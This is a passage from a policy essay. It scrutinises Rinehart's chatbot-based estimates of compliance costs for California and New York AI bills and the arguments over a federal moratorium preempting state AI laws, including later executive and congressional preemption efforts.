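An error that affected all his estimates equally would not change the ratios between them, but one of those ratios is misleading anyway. He writes that Claude's and Grok's estimates of the cost of risk assessments were ten times higher than the state's. The state's figure is an average of three scenarios in which 25, 50 or 100 percent of the businesses under the privacy act have to comply. The chatbots' total matches the scenario in which all of them do. If both estimates covered the same number of businesses,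 the chatbots' would be about six times higher.

Rinehart prefers the 100 percent scenario because, he argues, an estimate should assume that everyone a rule covers will comply. That misreads the scenarios, which differ in how many businesses the rule covers. It doesn't cover a business that falls under the privacy act but never uses automated technology for a significant decision. He also calculated costs at market rates, including $395 an hour for a software engineer, and got as much as $210 billion for automated decisions. He calls that the extreme case and doesn't rely on it.

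The agency adopted narrower rules in July 2025. People can now opt out only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules* reports that the official estimate of the ten-year cost to business fell from $10 billion to $4.8 billion, and that the agency expected $282 billion in benefits.

Rinehart did not examine the estimated benefits, though he could have made a good case against them. The California Privacy Protection Agency counted only reductions in cybercrime. In its *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024), it estimated that the original proposal would save $1.5 billion in 2027 and $66 billion in 2036. Californians reported about $2.2 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2023. Many losses go unreported and cybercrime is growing, but savings of thirty times the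 reported losses need more explanation than the agency gave. The California Department of Finance (2024) broadly accepted the method but asked why the rules would eventually raise investment across the state by nearly 36 percent. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a memo for the California Chamber of Commerce, Genest and Williams (2024) expected a substantial net loss.

For automated decisions, the part most like Colorado's law, the agency put no dollar value on the benefits. To match a cost of $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion, they would have to be worth roughly $50 to $75 per Californian over ten years. Many people might think it worth that much to know when software is used to make a decision about them and to be able to opt out. Rinehart's totals imply $460 to $720 per person, which would be much harder to justify.

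### AB 1018

AB 1018, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, went further than the privacy rules. It covered automated systems used in consequential decisions, including those about hiring, housing, utilities and health care. Developers would have had to evaluate each system every year and, from 2030, pay for outside audits. The evaluations would have had to document accuracy and any reasonably likely disparate impact, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Deployers would have had to notify people, let many of them ask for a human decision, and hear appeals.

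This time Rinehart used four chatbots, adding Google's Gemini, and had them supply the wages as well as the hours. He points out that Grok's listed wages average about $80 an hour, but its calculations used $65 and $70. Gemini gave no figure for the audits. Estimates of the ten-year cost per firm ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million, with most between $2 million and $6 million.

The top figure is hard to reconcile with the yearly costs. Claude's estimate had the highest first-year cost, up to $132,000 for a developer. A total of $8.3 million would require about $900,000 in each of the next nine years. Rinehart says that Claude's audits nearly double the annual cost after 2030, but that increase is far too small to produce such a total. The March slip would explain the difference, since $830,000 over ten years is $83,000 a year. If that is what happened, most of the estimates should be between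 $200,000 and $600,000.

That would matter to Rinehart's example of a community bank that stops using automated credit scoring because compliance would cost $3 million. If compliance cost $300,000 over a decade, the bank might well keep the automated scoring. But he adjusted Grok's figures to cover a single system, so a bank with several could pay more.

To estimate the cost to the whole economy, Rinehart asked the chatbots which industries the bill would affect and multiplied the cost per firm by state counts of businesses in those industries. Even when he assumed that only 5 percent had to comply, the totals ran from billions to low trillions of dollars. He warns that they are "sure to be higher than actual impact" and says he doesn't want to dwell on them. At $6 million per firm, a trillion-dollar total would require about 167,000 firms, more than three times as many as the privacy act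 covers. His data also count establishments rather than firms, so a chain with 200 branches may appear 200 times even if its head office runs one hiring system.

The state agencies' own estimates, which Rinehart also collected, are better evidence. UC Health, the University of California's hospital system, expected to spend $42 million at the start and about $24 million a year after that. The State Controller's Office expected to spend $3.6 million through 2028. The Judicial Council, which runs the courts, might have needed hundreds of millions of dollars a year, though the fiscal analysis called its costs unknown. The State Water Board warned that the definition could cover Excel workbooks. Agencies that may need money for a new duty have a reason to estimate high, but they know what software they use. For a large hospital system, the chatbots' figures may be too low.

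Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill in September 2025 for further talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents, CalMatters (2025) reported. It came back in August 2026, and OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) describes the new version as substantially narrower. Business groups still opposed it. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2026) called it a "cost driver" that still covered tools that merely assist human decision-makers, and criticized it for lacking Colorado's 60-day period for fixing violations. GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) records no action after August 30, when the bill was waiting for a Senate vote. The session ended the next day, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), so the bill appears to have died.

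The legislature did pass SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a human must corroborate the result and the worker must get a notice. Newsom had signed the bill by October 2, as Maxwell reported in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026). Rinehart had complained that AB 1018 treated a restaurant's scheduling software like a bank's loan screening, which SB 947 avoids by regulating one kind of decision.

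### New York's RAISE Act

Cost is a minor part of Rinehart's case against the RAISE Act, a frontier-model law like SB 1047. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart 2025), he argues mainly that AI models are the wrong point of control. Someone who wants to build a biological or chemical weapon needs dangerous materials, so Rinehart would focus on access to those. He adds that training a model to behave well prevents accidents better than it stops determined criminals, and that companies increasingly rely on filters and monitoring outside the model.

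Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which AI help made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. This supports Rinehart's view that information is not the main obstacle, at least for novices using models from mid-2025. But in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treats that much newer model as having reached its threshold for risks from known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic judged a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be below its higher threshold, for novel weapons. He agreed, but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

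A state can control both materials and models, for example by restricting the sale of a toxin and requiring an AI company to have a safety plan. The safety plan matters more if the sales restriction sometimes fails, and controls on materials don't address cyberattacks, which need no special materials.

Rinehart also thought the bill redundant. He asked why a developer should have to meet a standard of reasonableness as well if an independent audit certifies that it followed its safety protocol. The standard matters because a developer can follow a bad protocol perfectly. He questioned the five-year record-keeping rule too, but investigators need those records after an accident, as California's dispute with OpenAI over redacted messages suggests.

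The chatbots estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $100 an hour, the highest first-year figure is $281,000. The bill applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train, and $281,000 would add about 0.3 percent to the cost of a $100 million model. At $395 an hour, compliance would add 1.1 percent. Kevin Frazier, who generally favors lighter regulation, said on a Lawfare podcast that compliance costs are close to negligible for the largest AI companies as a share of their revenue.

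Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's author, argued that most AI companies already did nearly everything it required and that it would stop any of them from gaining by cutting corners. The chatbots' estimates of compliance hours are consistent with that. But they leave out the effect of overcautious lawyers, which could easily cost a frontier developer more than the paperwork. Rinehart had raised that problem against SB 1047, and he would have done better to raise it again than to count hours.

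Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The agreed fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the bill Rinehart criticized, fines would have started at $5 million for a $100 million model.

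### Testing the chatbots and putting them to work

Rinehart was inspired by a 2024 study in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people, used language models to simulate them, and checked how well the simulations matched the people's own answers. Rinehart has made no such check. He compares the chatbots' estimates with official ones, which he considers unreliable, so when the two differ, he cannot tell which is wrong.

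Agreement among the chatbots would not show that the estimates are right either, because they were trained on much of the same text, probably including companies' complaints about regulation. He treats their disagreement over the RAISE Act as a sign that the law's costs are unpredictable, but it may only mean that the chatbots are bad at estimating hours. He could test this by asking them to estimate the costs of an older rule and comparing their answers with the costs companies have since recorded. Until someone does that, the estimates are most useful as a list of tasks that officials may have forgotten.

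AI might also make his estimates obsolete. O'Keefe and Frazier expect it to take over much compliance work, such as running evaluations, compiling reports and watching for incidents. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do enough of the work to bring the cost below a set level. Small firms would gain the most because they have no compliance departments.

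In Claude's and Grok's figures for risk assessments, later years account for about three quarters of the ten-year cost. Much of that cost comes from updating documents, which AI should be able to do cheaply. A trigger would also give Rinehart some of the delay he wants without making the legislature start again. But people would go without the rule's protection until costs fell. Some costs would remain even then, because companies would still have to fix or withdraw systems that fail their tests, and any law that promises an appeal to a human would require paying someone to hear it.

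## The proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws

Rinehart had been opposing individual state AI bills when the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on May 22, 2025. The budget bill included a ten-year moratorium that, with few exceptions, would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation" limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

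The last of those categories was very broad. Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that it covered any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to materially influence or replace a human decision. It would probably have included an ordinary credit-scoring formula.

The main exception was for generally applicable laws, which cover conduct regardless of the technology used. States could still have enforced requirements that applied in the same way to non-AI systems doing a comparable job, so a ban on deceptive advertising would still have covered a chatbot. They could also have kept laws whose main purpose was to help companies adopt AI. The House version also exempted criminal penalties, according to *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper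 for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

Supporters used a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. But the Byrd rule bars provisions from such a bill if they have no effect on the budget or a merely incidental one. On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee replaced the outright ban with a provision that would deny federal broadband subsidies to states that regulated AI. This tied the moratorium more closely to spending, but it also let a state keep its AI laws if it gave up the subsidies.

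At the end of June, Republican Senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium. It exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses, unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The vote followed significant media scrutiny and bipartisan opposition, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

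### The lesson from privacy law

Rinehart published *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* two weeks before that vote. His support was qualified because ten years seemed too long for such a fast-moving technology. He wrote that five years "might be the sweet spot" because it would give Congress time to study AI and write a good law. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise proposed a five-year moratorium, but it collapsed.

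Rinehart credits the idea to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who proposed a moratorium in 2024 after watching states regulate privacy. Rinehart expected state AI law to develop as state privacy law had. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, and by June 2025 he counted 19 state privacy laws, each with its own requirements. A senior policy executive at a large technology company told him that the company could defend its practices in court but might never be "technically compliant".

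Thierer and his co-author Kevin Frazier also argue that the Constitution makes Congress responsible for commerce between states, and that Congress has often kept states out of national markets. In 1978 it stopped states from regulating airline fares and routes, and in 1998 it barred discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. They add that the early internet flourished without a federal internet bureau or 50 state computer commissions.

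The number of laws is a poor measure of the burden. Most state privacy laws follow a similar template, with California's as the main exception, and a company can often satisfy several by following the strictest. In a July 2025 speech that Rinehart later quoted to Congress, President Trump complained that "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules". That is a fair objection to letting one state's voters set policy for everyone else, but a company that builds its product for the strictest state doesn't need 50 compliance programs. The executive's remark suggests that this approach sometimes fails, because small differences in definitions and deadlines add up.

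Rinehart also blamed the lack of a federal privacy law largely on Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat "who chairs the key Senate committee". That explanation was out of date, because Cruz, who favored a moratorium, had replaced her as chair of the Commerce Committee in January 2025. Cantwell still had influence as the committee's senior Democrat, since a privacy bill would need 60 votes.

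### Which laws the moratorium would have stopped

Rinehart wrote that the moratorium "simply stops states from creating new, AI-only regulations for a while". The bill barred enforcement, so it also covered laws that states had already passed, and it did not stop them from passing new ones to enforce later. Haykel reviewed a sample of enacted laws and rated the risk the moratorium posed to each.

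| Enacted law | What it does | Haykel's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 (2024) | Bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate; requires notice to workers | Likely to fall |
| Utah SB 149 (2024) | Requires some businesses to disclose generative AI; creates liability for AI-related consumer violations | Likely to fall |
| Texas HB 4 (2023) | General privacy law with a right to opt out of automated profiling | Might fall |
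| Maine LD 1585 (2021) | Restricts facial recognition by public agencies | Might fall |
| New Hampshire HB 1688 (2024) | Bars state agencies from using AI to manipulate, discriminate or surveil | Unlikely to fall |

ARI opposed the moratorium as written, and Haykel reads it broadly. Frazier and Thierer, who supported it, read it more narrowly. They expected it to preempt only AI-specific additions to general privacy laws, not the general laws themselves, and they noted that courts often presume Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers. Whether it would preempt Texas's law is hard to judge on either reading, because that law's opt-out applies only to automated profiling. The Illinois and Utah laws specifically target AI, so the moratorium would preempt them even on the narrow reading.

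The exception for general laws was also harder to use than its supporters suggested. Frazier and Thierer advised a state worried about AI discrimination in lending to strengthen its anti-discrimination rules for all automated decision-making. But automated decision systems were one of the three categories the ban covered. To qualify for the exception, the rule would probably have had to apply also to a loan officer using a paper checklist. Colorado's AI Act, whose notice and appeal requirements applied only when software was used, would almost certainly not have qualified.

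Rinehart was right that fraud and consumer protection law would have remained in force. California could still have sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under its unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, but it could not have enforced SB 53's duty to report such incidents.

### Giving up the option to act

The strongest objection Rinehart had heard was that a moratorium limits states' options. This is awkward for him because he had urged states to wait so that they could keep the option to regulate later. He replied that leaving legislators that option often discourages investment. A moratorium gives up some flexibility, but companies know that for a fixed period, state rules won't keep changing.

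He had acknowledged the cost of uncertainty in *The Value of Waiting*, but only as a qualification to the main argument that a legislature could act as soon as it learned that a rule was worthwhile. Under a moratorium, a state that learns this after one year has to wait until the moratorium ends to act.

The earlier example shows how much that matters. A rule costs 100 and will turn out to be worth either 180 or 40, so acting now yields 10 and waiting one year yields about 38. If the state has to wait five years, or ten, the figures are

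½ × 80 ÷ 1.05⁵ ≈ 31

½ × 80 ÷ 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 25

Both are still better than acting now, but only if the missing rule would have prevented little harm in the meantime. For a one-year wait, that harm must be less than 28. For a five-year pause, it must be less than about 21 in total, or roughly 4 a year, and for a ten-year pause, less than about 1.5 a year. These limits support Rinehart's preference for five years over ten, and they would support a shorter pause even more. Greater certainty for investors would raise the limits, but he doesn't estimate what that certainty is worth.

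The moratorium might have been worth less than Rinehart expected. The bill did not define "regulating", and Frazier and Thierer warned that its ambiguities could lead to lawsuits. Congress could also have ended the moratorium or passed its own rules at any time.

That last possibility also helps Rinehart's case, because the moratorium would have bound only the states. If Congress could be relied on to act once the evidence was clear, the country would keep its option to regulate, but it would still lose some of the evidence that state laws provide. Rinehart's favorite example of a badly drafted law is Colorado's, and legislators elsewhere could learn from it only because Colorado had passed it.

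### Would Congress have used the time?

Rinehart expected critics to say that Congress is too slow. He answered that state laws let its members avoid hard decisions by pointing to the states. Without that "escape hatch", he argued, the pressure to write a national law would be much stronger.

Governor Polis also backed the moratorium, although he had signed Colorado's AI Act. He wanted to suspend state AI laws for several years while Congress wrote "a true 50-state solution". Rinehart found his support remarkable. It shows that worry about a patchwork of state laws extends beyond the industry and the Republican Party, but it gives little indication of whether Congress would have acted.

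Forty state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress in May 2025 to reject the moratorium. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, and the writers Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier also opposed federal limits on state AI laws. Opponents argue that states respond to new harms faster than Congress, which may never act. A pause could even reduce the pressure on Congress to act, because the companies that would gain most from a single national rule would already be free of the state laws they dislike.

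The history of privacy law supports the critics. Before 2018, Congress could not use comprehensive state privacy laws as an excuse for inaction, because there were none, and it still did not pass a law of its own. Its most serious attempts came in 2022 and 2024, after states had started to act. The internet tax ban that Frazier and Thierer cite is also an awkward precedent for a moratorium. Congress enacted it as a temporary measure in 1998, kept extending it, and made it permanent in 2016. That suited its supporters, who wanted no such taxes, but it should worry anyone who supports a pause in order to get a better law.

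By the end of 2025, Thierer himself called Congress "such a dysfunctional mess" that it could not create a national framework. He was explaining, in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws*, why the White House had decided to act alone. If he was right, a moratorium that summer would probably have meant years without new rules at the state or federal level.

Rinehart could reply that leaving states free to regulate AI has not produced a federal law either. Seventeen months after the Senate vote, Congress has not passed one.

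### A second attempt and an executive order

In *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization*, his testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on November 18, 2025, Rinehart called the spread of state laws the "single biggest risk to AI innovation" and asked for a "narrowly tailored" preemption bill. He did not say which laws the bill should override or for how long, and he did not repeat his call for a five-year pause.

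His emphasis had also changed. In June he presented the pause as a way to give Congress time to write national rules. In November he told Congress that it did not need a sweeping new framework. He said it should clarify existing law, extend it where appropriate, and stop states from competing to regulate. He also suggested safe harbors and test programs for AI in areas such as contracting.

Rinehart relied on estimates of what Colorado's AI Act would cost the state government. The first official estimate assumed no new spending. It rose to nearly $650,000 a year just before the bill passed, and by 2025 the state's budget director expected $2.5 million to $5 million. Polis thought it might reach $6 million. The original forecast was bad and the increase is large, but even $6 million is only about a dollar per resident. Rinehart also repeated his doubtful AI-generated estimate for AB 1018 and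 proposed that Congress try out similar ones.

The day after Rinehart testified, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders were already making another attempt. Congress declined to put a moratorium in the annual defense bill, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead.

The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told agencies to consider withholding broadband and other federal money from states with "onerous" laws, much like the condition in the Senate's version of the moratorium. A president cannot override state laws alone, although Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) described the order as one "to override state AI laws". The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) points out that the Constitution gives him no such power and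 that Congress has not delegated it. LawAI agrees that the order did not preempt any state law and could not have done so.

The task force therefore has to persuade judges. It could argue that the state laws violate the dormant Commerce Clause, an objection Rinehart had raised against SB 1047. A state would probably lose if its law burdened out-of-state developers and exempted its own. LawAI expects the laws named in the order, and the best-known state laws on frontier models, to survive such a challenge.

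The threat of a lawsuit can still persuade a legislature to change a law. Colorado replaced its AI Act three weeks after the Justice Department joined xAI's case, before any court had ruled on the constitutional claims. But the state had been trying to rewrite the law since well before the order, so federal pressure was only part of the reason.

CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* criticizes the administration for attacking state laws long before any durable federal framework existed. Rinehart does not appear to have published a view on the order.

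### The price of preemption

ARI's main complaint about the 2025 moratorium was that it would have made states give up their laws without offering federal protections in return. Haykel accepted that preemption could spare small companies high compliance costs and help American firms compete, but he objected to removing state safeguards without replacing them.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft covers transparency and audits and could override three state laws on frontier developers. Its preemption would last three years and apply to state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*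 (2026). Laws on how employers or lenders use AI, such as Colorado's, would seem to fall mostly outside it.

| | House moratorium, 2025 | Obernolte–Trahan draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | Three years |
| State laws affected | Those regulating AI or automated decisions | Those specifically regulating the development of AI models |
| New federal duties for developers | None | Transparency and audits |

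The draft still drew criticism. One AI safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) describes state lawmakers' fear of losing their power to respond to harms. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) notes that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

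The draft's history also counts against Rinehart's theory of pressure. LawAI describes months of intense negotiation in which Obernolte struggled to find a Democrat who would sign on. He needed one because a bill that overrides state laws cannot pass the Senate on Republican votes alone, and Democrats could ask for federal safety rules in exchange. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Republicans would already have had the preemption they wanted and less reason to make that trade.

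The next proposals would require more of developers. On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces to the earlier draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the developer's size. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. SB 1047 had included a duty of care, and Rinehart had attacked it, but the bill did not let officials decide in advance which models a company could release.

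Rinehart does not seem to have commented publicly on any of these proposals. He testified to the Senate Banking Committee a week after the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared, but *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) dealt with productivity and jobs and did not mention preemption. He advised Congress to plan for several possible futures and collect better data.

The November midterms make a moratorium without federal rules much less likely. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Trump can veto what they pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will push Democrats toward lighter rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think a federal standard is possible but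 expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election.
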